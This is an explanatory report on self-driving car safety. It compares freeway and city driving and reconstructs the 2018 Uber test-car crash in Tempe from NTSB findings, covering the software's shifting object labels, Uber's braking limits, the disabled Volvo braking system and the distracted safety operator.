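# Self-driving car crashes on public roads, and how highway and city performance differ

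## How self-driving cars work and how freeways differ from city streets

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake in place of a person, for all or part of a trip. Carmakers sell limited versions to private buyers, and several companies run driverless taxis in American cities. The largest of these companies is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Self-driving cars share the road with people who never chose to ride in them, and some have killed or injured people, including a pedestrian whom an Uber test car struck in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. This report examines where these systems fail and whether they can handle highways but not cities.

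Whether self-driving cars perform better on highways than on city streets depends on the kind of system and on what counts as a highway. Highways seem easier because everyone travels in the same direction between painted lines, while city streets have cyclists, delivery vans and children. That pattern fits some of the systems that carmakers sell, but it fits Waymo badly. Waymo's taxis are relatively safe and cause few significant injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). They kept operating on California's surface streets after the state barred them from its freeways in November 2026.

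### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

Engineers and lawmakers sort these systems on a scale from 0 to 5 by how a person and a machine divide the work. The engineering association SAE International defines the scale in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 system, usually called driver assistance, controls both at once, but the driver has to watch the road, deal with whatever the system misses and remain responsible throughout. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within set conditions. The person may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over on request, and the system has to keep driving for at least several seconds after making that request.

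At Level 4, which includes driverless taxis, nobody needs to be ready to take over the driving. If a part fails or the car meets conditions the system wasn't designed for, the system must bring the car to a stable stop without help. SAE International calls this a "minimal risk condition." A Level 5 system isn't limited to set conditions. The term "automated driving system" covers only Levels 3 to 5.

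The manufacturer assigns the level based on the role it intends for the person, not on how well the software drives, though people often read the scale as a ranking of skill. Airport shuttles on their own enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, though a Level 3 system on an open road in bad weather has a much harder job. The level applies to a feature rather than a whole car, so the same car may offer a Level 2 feature for the freeway and a Level 4 feature for parking.

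An automation level means little without the system's operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. One of SAE International's examples is a feature that works only on freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. Uber's test car in Tempe had nearly the opposite domain. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that Uber allowed the software to drive on premapped urban and rural roads but not on highways. It could drive at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in any weather short of heavy rain or snow.

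Under SAE International's definitions, Level 3 and 4 features must monitor whether they are within the conditions they were designed for and prevent operation outside them, but Level 1 and 2 features don't have to. A driver may therefore be able to switch on a Level 1 or 2 freeway feature on a road with crossings, and the definitions leave it to the driver to avoid doing so.

### What the sensors measure

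Of the three main sensors, only cameras can read a sign or tell a red signal from a green one. A camera does not measure distance directly, so software infers it from an object's size and position in the image, or by comparing images from two cameras mounted side by side. Darkness and glare make the images worse.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance by timing their echoes. The shift in an echo's frequency shows how fast an object is approaching or receding. Radar works in the dark and works well in fog, but it shows shapes only coarsely.

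Lidar measures distance by timing how long pulses of laser light take to bounce back. A pulse that hits something 30 metres away returns after about 0.2 millionths of a second. Many pulses together produce a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings as a set of points. The picture shows shape and distance well but has no colour.

Uber's test car used lidar, radar and cameras, and the NTSB described the range of each. A lidar unit on the roof scanned 360 degrees, with a range of a little over 100 metres. Eight radars alternated between a 20-degree beam that reached 180 metres and a 90-degree beam that reached 65 metres. The eleven cameras had no fixed range because detection depended on an object's size and visibility.

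The car also carried a detailed map of each permitted route, including kerbs, lane markings, signals and buildings. The software located the car by comparing sensor data with this map, and used satellite positioning only to find the starting point. Such a map greatly reduces the software's work because most of the scene is already known, but it helps less with recent changes, such as a lane closed that morning for roadworks.

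### From perception to prediction to planning

Suppose a person steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead of a self-driving car travelling at 25 mph, or about 11 metres a second. The first stage is perception. Lidar detects something upright and narrow, and the cameras capture a shape like the people in the images engineers used to train the software. Radar also detects the person but provides little information about their speed, because they are moving across the beam. The software therefore calculates their sideways speed from changes in their position. It combines the sensor data into a single object with a position, a speed, a heading and the label "pedestrian".

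Next, the software predicts several paths the person might follow over the coming seconds, such as crossing the road, stopping at the edge or turning back. It then plans a path and speed that keep the car clear of the likely ones. At an ordinary walking pace, the person needs about 2.5 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide, and a car that did not slow would arrive after 2.7 seconds, which is far too close. Slowing gently at once barely disturbs the passengers, and the car can still brake hard if the person stops halfway. The software repeats this cycle many times a second.

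An error in an early step can affect later ones, so the software can mispredict an object's movement even when every sensor works as intended. In Uber's software, an object's label determined which paths the prediction step considered. If the software labelled an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle, it normally assumed that the object would continue along the lane. If it could not identify the object, it assigned it no goal, treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The software also assigned no goal to a correctly labelled pedestrian away from a crosswalk, although it could still predict a crossing from the person's measured speed.

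Software can also label every object correctly and still misinterpret the scene. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, argued after the California ban that an automated vehicle can identify every feature of a road and yet many times "can't understand context" (WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026). For example, software may detect each traffic cone in a row, but it must also infer that the row closes the lane and that people may be working behind it, which a human driver does without effort.

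### What freeways remove and what they add

A freeway has ramps instead of crossings, no traffic lights or pedestrians, and a barrier or median between the two directions of traffic. This makes it much easier to predict what other vehicles will do, because nearly all of them move in the same direction at a similar speed and can only stay in their lane, change lanes or leave. Two cars going the same way at 70 mph are almost stationary relative to each other. The easier prediction gives manufacturers a reason to start with freeways, and many of SAE International's examples of Level 2 and Level 3 features are freeway features.

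Higher speeds on freeways make it harder for a car to stop safely when it cannot continue. On a 25 mph street it can usually stop where it is and only delay the traffic behind it, but a car stopped in a freeway lane is an obstacle that other drivers approach at 70 mph. SAE International's definitions allow a car to reach a "minimal risk condition" by stopping in its current path, but in their freeway example the car leaves the active lanes first. To do that, a system that may have just lost a sensor has to find a gap, change lanes and reach a shoulder, if there is one.

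Freeways are orderly only in normal conditions. Roadworks, crashes and police stops shift the lanes and put people on foot in them. A Level 3 system can then hand control to the person in the driver's seat, but a driverless taxi has no such person. The nearest substitute is a remote assistant, who can suggest a way around a construction site while the software keeps driving, but this helps only if the software detects that it needs advice. California imposed its freeway ban because Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones.

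City streets are the opposite in most of these ways. They have more kinds of road users, each with more possible paths, and parked cars hide some of them until the last moment. At signals and junctions, and around turning traffic, the car has to determine who goes first. But speeds are lower, pausing is usually harmless, and there is more time to correct a mistake.

A highway is any major through road. Every freeway is a highway, but many highways, including divided ones with high speed limits, have junctions where traffic from a side road drives straight across. These roads combine freeway speeds with the crossing traffic of city streets. A system described as working on highways may therefore work on freeways but be dangerous on a road that looks much the same through the windscreen.

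### Stopping distance

The difference that speed makes is simple to calculate. A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking:

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the rate at which the brakes reduce the speed. (The second term comes from braking for *v/a* seconds at an average of half the initial speed.) The table uses 7 metres per second squared for *a*, the limit that Uber set on its test car's automatic braking. This is firm braking, about 0.7 of the acceleration due to gravity. For illustration, the table assumes a reaction time of one second.

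| Speed | Distance covered in 1 second | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 11 m | 9 m | 20 m |
| 45 mph (20.1 m/s) | 20 m | 29 m | 49 m |
| 70 mph (31.3 m/s) | 31 m | 70 m | 101 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so going from 25 to 70 mph multiplies the speed by 2.8 and the braking distance by almost 8. If a wet road halves the grip, the braking distance doubles, to about 140 metres at 70 mph.

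If the software recognises a stationary obstacle in the lane 50 metres ahead, a car travelling at 25 mph stops with 30 metres to spare, and a car at 45 mph stops just short. A car at 70 mph hits the obstacle at about 60 mph, because it covers most of the 50 metres before the brakes take effect. At that speed, a car needs roughly the whole range of a lidar like the one on Uber's car to stop, so for any margin it would have to rely on cameras and the narrow beam of the long-range radar. The software has fewer things to recognise on a freeway than on city streets, but it has to recognise them from much further away.

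### Missed hazards and false alarms

A car that braked whenever it was in doubt would often brake needlessly, because doubt is much more common than real hazards. Even software that is rarely fooled by plastic bags, steam or shadows can brake mostly for harmless objects. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one in 10,000 doubtful objects is a real hazard, and that the software catches 99 percent of the real hazards but wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless objects. It will then brake for about 100 harmless objects for every real hazard.

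The SAE International definitions give an example in which a driverless car stops for something in its lane that appears too large to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through the car's cameras and finds an empty bag. This stop would cause a delay of a few seconds on a quiet street, but it could kill someone on a freeway. If two cars brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance it travels before its driver reacts. For a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, that distance is 17 metres at 25 mph and 47 metres at 70 mph, and many drivers follow more closely than that.

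Engineers therefore have to set a threshold. If *p* is the probability that an object is a real hazard, braking makes sense when

$$p \times C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p) \times C_{\text{false}}$$

where the two *C*s stand for the harm from a missed hazard and the harm from needless braking. Lowering the threshold catches more hazards and triggers more false alarms. Raising it does the reverse. Only better perception improves both at once. And there's no single correct setting for all roads, because higher speed raises both harms, and by amounts that depend on who is in front and who is behind.

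When Uber's software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the person in the driver's seat took over. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms might set off extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. At 45 mph, a car travels 20 metres in that second. Uber had also capped the braking at 7 metres per second squared, although the Tempe police calculated that the car could have averaged about 9 on that road, enough to shorten the braking distance from 29 metres to 22. These limits made the ride smoother and unnecessary braking less likely, but they left more of the emergency braking to the person in the driver's seat.

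### Why rare situations are hard to learn

Modern driving software learns much of its behaviour from examples, but few of those examples show the situations that kill people. For example, a car could have driven the stretch of road in Tempe where the crash happened for a long time without meeting anyone on foot in its lane. The stretch had no sidewalks, and records for the previous ten years showed no pedestrian deaths or injuries there. After the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians near the site in 24 hours, a number probably inflated by a musical event nearby. The northbound lanes alone carried 16,800 vehicles a day.

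Fleets gain experience of rare situations slowly. If a situation arises on average once in a million miles, a fleet has to drive about three million miles to have a 95 percent chance of meeting it even once, and one encounter is very little to learn from. Large fleets do cover such distances, but miles driven in different places or with different software are not interchangeable. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, studied how an insurer might price the risk of Waymo's cars, using 648 crashes over some 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. More than 90 percent of the miles came from three of the four areas, and the data became sparse once Jang divided them by place, period and software version. Each new release also changes the car's software, so crash data from earlier versions are only partly evidence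 about the current one.

Location matters for a similar reason. Cities differ in their mix of road types, density of junctions and weather, and Jang suggests that software trained mostly on Phoenix streets might do worse at first in San Francisco's tighter grid. The model allows for this assumption, but Jang did not measure it. It seems sensible, and would apply equally to a move from streets to freeways.

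On a closed test track, engineers can send a dummy into the road a hundred times, at different speeds and in different light, without endangering anyone. But they can stage only the situations they have already thought of. Manufacturers also test on public roads to find the situations they haven't, with other people nearby.

### Who oversees the cars in the United States

Several public bodies share responsibility for that risk. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for vehicles, investigates defects and oversees recalls. A recall is a manufacturer's formal remedy for a safety defect, usually a software update in the case of an automated car. The NTSB investigates crashes, determines their probable causes and issues recommendations, but it does not assign blame and cannot enforce its recommendations. States license drivers, register vehicles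 and enforce traffic law, as the Eno Center for Transportation's *NHTSA to States* (2016) explains. Some also decide who may test or run automated cars on their roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the areas where a company may operate. A planned taxi service may also need approval from the Public Utilities Commission, as Waymo's did in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). The DMV imposed its freeway ban by changing Waymo's permit, a power it has only within California, as Potter (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. No federal standard yet tests how well the software drives. The US Department of Transportation announced plans for the first such standards in September 2026, in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National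 AV Strategy* (2026).

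## Uber in Tempe, 2018: what the software detected and why it did not brake

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself along Mill Avenue in Tempe hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to Transport Topics (2019), the NTSB had never before investigated a fatal crash of a self-driving test vehicle. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The software kept tracking her but never braked, and the car hit her at 39 mph. The safety operator, whose job was to catch such errors, was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact.

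The failure came after the car detected Herzberg, when the software had to work out what she was, where she was going and whether to brake. Early explanations blamed the darkness instead. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018), a paper from two months after the crash, mentioned reports that poor light had kept the car from detecting her, and tested object-recognition programs on the dashboard video that Uber had released. She appears in that video only about two seconds before the impact, but NTSB investigators who went to the site at the same time of night could see considerably better than the video suggests. Darkness also makes no difference to radar or lidar, and the car recorded no sensor faults during the trip.

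### The last six seconds

Herzberg was walking from a wide median on the car's left towards the right-hand side of the road. The car was in the right-hand of two through lanes. When the radar first detected her, she was about 3 metres out from the median, where two left-turn lanes begin to form. She still had to cross the left through lane to reach the car's path. The road was dry and lit by street lights, and the speed limit was 45 mph. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) further on.

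The table is based on data that the car recorded and the NTSB published. The software labeled an object "other" when it could not identify it.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane |
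| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The car slowed towards the end because the software had already planned to slow down for a right turn at the next junction, not because of Herzberg.

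The software first placed her partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact. Because it treated her as stationary, it planned to steer past her on the right, the side she was walking towards. The software didn't detect an emergency until three tenths of a second later, when she had moved too far across for that plan to work.

### How each new label erased her movement

NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the system had "waffled" between labels, Transport Topics reported. The label changes did so much harm in Tempe because the software discarded information each time. Changing a label need not be dangerous in itself, since a car should avoid both bicycles and pedestrians.

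Software predicts where an object is going from its tracking history, the record of where the object has been. Two positions half a second apart are enough for a rough speed and direction. Uber's software used this history only while the object's label stayed the same. When the label changed, the software treated the object as new and left the earlier positions out of its prediction, so it predicted Herzberg's path as if she had just appeared in the road and had never moved.

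At 4.2 seconds, for example, the lidar had been detecting her for a full second when the label changed from "other" to "vehicle", and the software predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds the label had held long enough for the software to have some history of her positions again, so it predicted movement, but in the wrong direction. By default it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and a few recent positions were not enough to correct this.

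The "other" label was no safer, because it made the software treat Herzberg as stationary. For about four seconds, the software switched between predicting that she would stand still and predicting that she would travel up the next lane. In both predictions she stayed out of the car's lane, so the software did not slow the car.

Judging by the lane widths in the NTSB's description, the pedestrian covered about 9 metres in 5.6 seconds, a brisk and apparently steady walk. A straight line through two of her earlier positions would have put her in the car's lane at about the time the car arrived. Software that kept those positions could have predicted this without deciding whether she was a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown.

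Even a correct label would not have guaranteed that the software predicted the crossing, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Fortune (2019), summarising documents that the NTSB released that November, reported that Uber hadn't programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. This is nearly right, but the software could still predict a crossing from a person's measured speed if it kept labelling the person a pedestrian. In Tempe it failed to keep a stable label, which made this prediction unreliable.

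It is less clear why the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, attributes this to the missing crosswalk. But the rules it describes limit the goal the software assigned to a pedestrian, not its ability to recognise one. The bicycle at her side may have made her shape harder to classify, but the investigators did not test this.

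*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) cites the changing labels in its case for a new way of scoring detection and tracking. It argues that existing measures give no information about the safety of a whole perception system, including how critical each object is. A simple count of detections, for example, would give Uber's software a high score for those 5.6 seconds because it tracked an object until the impact, even though it was wrong about the object that mattered for safety.

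### Action suppression and the rule on unavoidable crashes

Uber limited the car's braking to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) and its jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). At that rate, the car needs 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s². If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and started "action suppression", the one-second delay before braking described earlier.

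The operator was supposed to take over during this one-second pause, but the system gave no alert when it began. If the danger remained after the pause, the software calculated whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, and never braked hard just to make the collision less severe.

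In Tempe the pause lasted from 1.2 seconds to 0.2 seconds before the impact. When it ended, no braking within the limits could have prevented the collision, so the alarm sounded. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and the data don't show whether the gentle slowing had started by then. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Under the rule on unavoidable crashes, the software braked to its limit if it calculated that it could stop half a metre short of a person. If the person was a metre closer, it hardly braked at all, even though braking to its limit would have reduced the collision to a slow bump.

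The pause is easier to defend, given Uber's worry about false alarms. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. These crashes make the worry reasonable, but the NTSB does not record how many followed a needless stop. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause might make technical sense in software still under development. It objected to combining the pause with a refusal to brake for an unavoidable crash, which left the operator as almost the only protection.

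The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* said that, according to Uber, emergency braking was "not enabled" while the computer was driving and the system was not designed to alert the operator. It also put the recognition of the emergency at 1.3 seconds and the threshold for emergency braking at 6.5 m/s². The final investigation corrected all of this. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s² in an emergency, but only after the pause and only if doing so would prevent the collision.

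### How much room the car had

The recorded speeds make it possible to compare the distance left at each stage with the distance the car needed. If braking reached 7 m/s² at once, the braking distance would be the usual *v²/2a*. With a limit *j* on how fast braking may build, it becomes

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + \frac{v\,a}{2j} - \frac{a^3}{24j^2}$$

The middle term matters most here. With Uber's limits, *a/2j* is 0.7 seconds, so the slow build-up of braking adds about as much distance as driving for 0.7 seconds without braking. The last term subtracts only about half a metre. The table leaves out any reaction time or pause. The 107 metres is the NTSB's estimate, and the other remaining distances come from adding up the recorded speeds.

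| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Needed at 7 m/s² at once | Needed with the 5 m/s³ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | 28 m | 41 m |
| 2.6 | 50 m | 28 m | 42 m |
| 1.2 | 22 m | 27 m | 40 m |

When the software first detected Herzberg, the car had more than twice the distance it needed to stop, even with the slow build-up of braking. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact, the car could have stopped with about 8 metres to spare. The last moment when it could have stopped within Uber's braking limits was about 2.2 seconds before the impact, when the software was predicting that she would ride away up the left lane.

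By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time at 7 m/s². Braking at that full rate immediately would still have slowed it to about 18 mph at impact, with roughly a fifth of the energy it had at 39 mph. The limit on how quickly braking could increase removes most of this benefit. If braking starts from zero and increases by 5 m/s² each second, it is still below 7 m/s² when the car has covered the 22 metres, and the car hits her at about 35 mph. Including the gentle slowing already under way for the turn lowers this to about 32 mph.

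Action suppression therefore mattered less in this crash than it first appears. Without the pause, the car would have sounded an alarm and begun slowing gently a second earlier, but the rule on unavoidable crashes would still have prevented harder braking. Without either the pause or that rule, the car would still have crashed at over 30 mph because of the limit on how quickly braking could build up. Within Uber's braking limits, the car could have stopped in time only with a better prediction made at least a second earlier.

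Uber chose those limits, however, and the car could brake harder. At the roughly 9 m/s² that the Tempe police calculated, it needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph, and it had 22 left. Because brakes take a moment to reach full force, the car would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo XC90 came from the factory with City Safety, a system that warned the driver of a likely collision and braked automatically if the driver did not respond. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists as well as other vehicles. The car switched City Safety off whenever Uber's software took over the driving, and switched it on again when a person drove.

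Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two technical reasons for switching off City Safety. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. And if both systems called for braking at once, the car's brake module could not prioritize one command over the other. Switching off City Safety solved both problems, but Uber did not replace all of its functions. City Safety had no one-second pause, and it braked to soften a collision as well as to prevent one.

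Volvo later simulated how City Safety would have responded. Its engineers knew the car's position and speed, and varied Herzberg's walking speed and the angle of her path to produce 20 versions of the crash. In these simulations, the system identified her as on a collision course from 50 metres away, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started automatic braking at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

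Automatic braking at 1.4 seconds before impact starts only slightly before Uber's software recognised the emergency, at 1.2 seconds. The outcome differs mainly because the car brakes immediately and hard. In the 17 versions without a collision, the car didn't need to stop, because slowing down gave Herzberg enough time to walk out of its path. In the real crash, she was already slightly past the middle of the car's front when it hit her, so even a short delay would have helped.

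The warning might have mattered as much as the brakes, because it would have sounded more than two seconds before the alarm in Uber's system did. An operator who looked up at once would have had a brief chance to brake or steer.

Volvo ran these simulations of its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. That assumption matters at night, because City Safety relied on a camera as well as radar, and Uber's forward camera showed Herzberg only about two seconds before the impact. The results also seem inconsistent with City Safety's stated limits. The system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians and cyclists at speeds up to 43 mph, about the speed of Uber's car, but it could reduce speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. From 43 mph, that leaves an impact speed of at least 13 mph, whereas the simulation results include impacts at under 10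 mph. The NTSB gives both sets of figures without reconciling them.

Physical tests support the general finding, though not the exact numbers. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates new cars for safety, had tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology. At speeds up to 37 mph, somewhat slower than the car in Tempe, the S90 avoided an adult pedestrian crossing its path. Claims Journal (2018) reported that David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US group backed by insurers, also concluded that Volvo's system would have prevented or mitigated the crash. He said only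 that Herzberg might have lived.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had changed most of the rules described above. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and used them with the new label to predict the object's path. It could also assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk.

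Uber removed action suppression in stages, first shortening the pause and testing the effect. The software could now brake in an emergency even when braking would only make a collision less severe. Uber also raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up from 5 to 20 m/s³, so that it could reach 7 m/s² in about a third of a second. On the figures above, braking under the new limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed in Tempe to about 24 mph.

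Within nine months, Uber and Volvo resolved the conflict that had led Uber to switch off City Safety. Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command should take priority. City Safety now stayed on while Uber's software drove.

At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that this version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber said the car would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and avoided the crash. From that distance, braking at less than 3 m/s² would have been enough to stop the car.

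Uber ran this test itself, on a crash whose details it already knew, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians. The test also cannot show which change improved the software's response. The new rules on history and goals don't explain why the software now recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. That improvement probably came from the other changes in the September version, which the NTSB mentions but does not describe. Uber had planned some of its changes before the crash.

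### The kind of road and the speed

The software that failed to predict Herzberg's path was the version Uber used on city streets, so the crash does not show a highway system failing in a city. Uber kept its Tempe tests off highways and capped them at 45 mph. The test route was an 11.2-mile loop that included downtown Tempe, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The company had also tested Volvo XC90s on highways, but with software configured for the way a truck moves, according to a footnote in the NTSB's technical document.

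Mill Avenue is a demanding city street because traffic is fast and pedestrians are rare. At the crash site, the road has several lanes in each direction and a median 71 feet (22 metres) wide.

When Uber resumed testing, it limited its cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car at that speed that recognises a person 1.2 seconds ahead, as late as in Tempe, has about 13 metres left. With the old limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would need about 16 metres to stop and would hit the person at roughly 14 mph. The new limit shortens the stopping distance to about 11 metres, so the car would stop in time.

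Uber told the NTSB that it had seen no increase in false alarms after removing action suppression, but its cars were then driving at up to 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe.

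## Uber in Tempe, 2018: the safety operator, the company and the state

Uber's software had failed to predict Herzberg's path, and Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. That left the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, 44, as the last safeguard. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip.

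The board also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency, the decline in a person's attention while supervising a machine that usually works. It attributed these failures to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it cited were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired.

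Herzberg's blood contained methamphetamine at a level that the NTSB considered a strong sign of impairment. Investigators could not tell whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake. Signs on the median prohibited crossing, but the median also had a brick path that looked like a walkway. The city replaced the path with rocks after the crash. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, so the company had good reason to plan for it.

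### What the operator was doing

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez throughout the trip. Before setting off, she took a phone from her backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console. Her account streamed a television show from 9:16 pm to 9:59 pm, and the crash happened at 9:58. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that, moments before the crash, she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators recorded events. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that time.

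In the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads before the crash, Vasquez spent nearly 11 minutes (34 percent) looking down towards the bottom of the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue, during the first of her two loops of the test route. At 45 mph, a car covers more than 500 metres in that time. In roughly the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. Her final look began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds, almost the whole time that the car's sensors were tracking Herzberg.

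The evidence that the operator was watching the show is indirect. The phone was out of the camera's view, and the streaming records prove only that the show was playing. But she kept looking towards where she had put the phone, and the tablet, which was mounted higher up, needed no input from her during the last 19 minutes.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, 243 feet (74 metres) from the crash site, just as Herzberg entered the left through lane. The board calculated that an operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time.

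That estimate seems cautious. It is roughly the 3.9 seconds minus the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, but a braking car covers only about half the distance it would at a steady speed. The car needed about 21 metres to stop from 44 mph, which left the operator 53 metres, or about 2.7 seconds, to react. Someone who reacted in 1.5 seconds would have had about a second to spare.

Herzberg would have been visible despite the darkness. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothing beside the median from 637 feet (194 metres) away, although the driver knew what to look for. Tempe's police chief initially said the crash would have been difficult to avoid, but her department later concluded that it was "entirely avoidable".

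### Why the board considered the distraction foreseeable

People are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and research the NTSB cited suggests they get worse as failures become rarer. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a test car makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles and averages 25 mph. Its operator waits about 40 hours for each mistake and then has two or three seconds to correct it. If engineers halve the number of mistakes, the wait doubles but the operator has no more time to react. Vasquez had completed the 11.2-mile route 73 times with the software driving, or about 820 miles.

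Automation complacency was a known problem before the Tempe crash. Researchers had found it in simulated industrial monitoring and in air traffic control, and investigators had found it in aviation crashes and in the 1995 grounding of a passenger ship, the *Royal Majesty*, near Nantucket. The NTSB had also warned about it on the road. In 2017, after investigating a crash in Florida, it asked six makers of cars with driver assistance to develop better ways to detect and alert inattentive drivers.

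It is less clear whether complacency explains what Vasquez did. The term usually means that someone who trusts a machine monitors it too little, whereas streaming a television show while driving deliberately breaks the rules. The NTSB called the 26.5-second look deliberate, but also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. It did not compare her attention under automation with her attention when she drove manually, and people also use phones in ordinary cars.

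However, automation removes an immediate consequence of looking away. A driver steering by hand who looked down for 26.5 seconds at that speed would almost certainly leave the lane. When Vasquez did it, the car kept driving normally, and her experience gave her no reason to expect otherwise.

She also responded to an alert nineteen minutes before the crash. The software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds after the alert sounded. In the emergency, the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. Until then, Uber's system depended on her watching the road without any prompt, which the research suggests people do badly.

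### How Uber supervised its operators

Uber's written procedures required the operator to watch the road and the software's behaviour, take over in an emergency and report unusual events on the tablet. Uber banned phone use. The operator also had to keep her hands hovering above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, but the company required a break only after 4.5 hours of sustained driving. Training lasted at least three weeks and included closed-course exercises with motorised dummies as pedestrians. Operators had to pass written and driving tests before Uber approved them.

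Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording events simpler and that the change let it run more test cars. Vasquez began her training in the recording role and switched to working alone in October 2017, about five months before the crash.

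Uber maintained that the second person had been there to handle data, not for safety. Some employees had reportedly warned managers that operators working alone would find it harder to stay alert. The NTSB agreed that working alone made this harder. A second person could spot hazards and remind the driver of her duties, while a lone operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet. A colleague in the next seat would also have made it harder for the driver to stream a television show.

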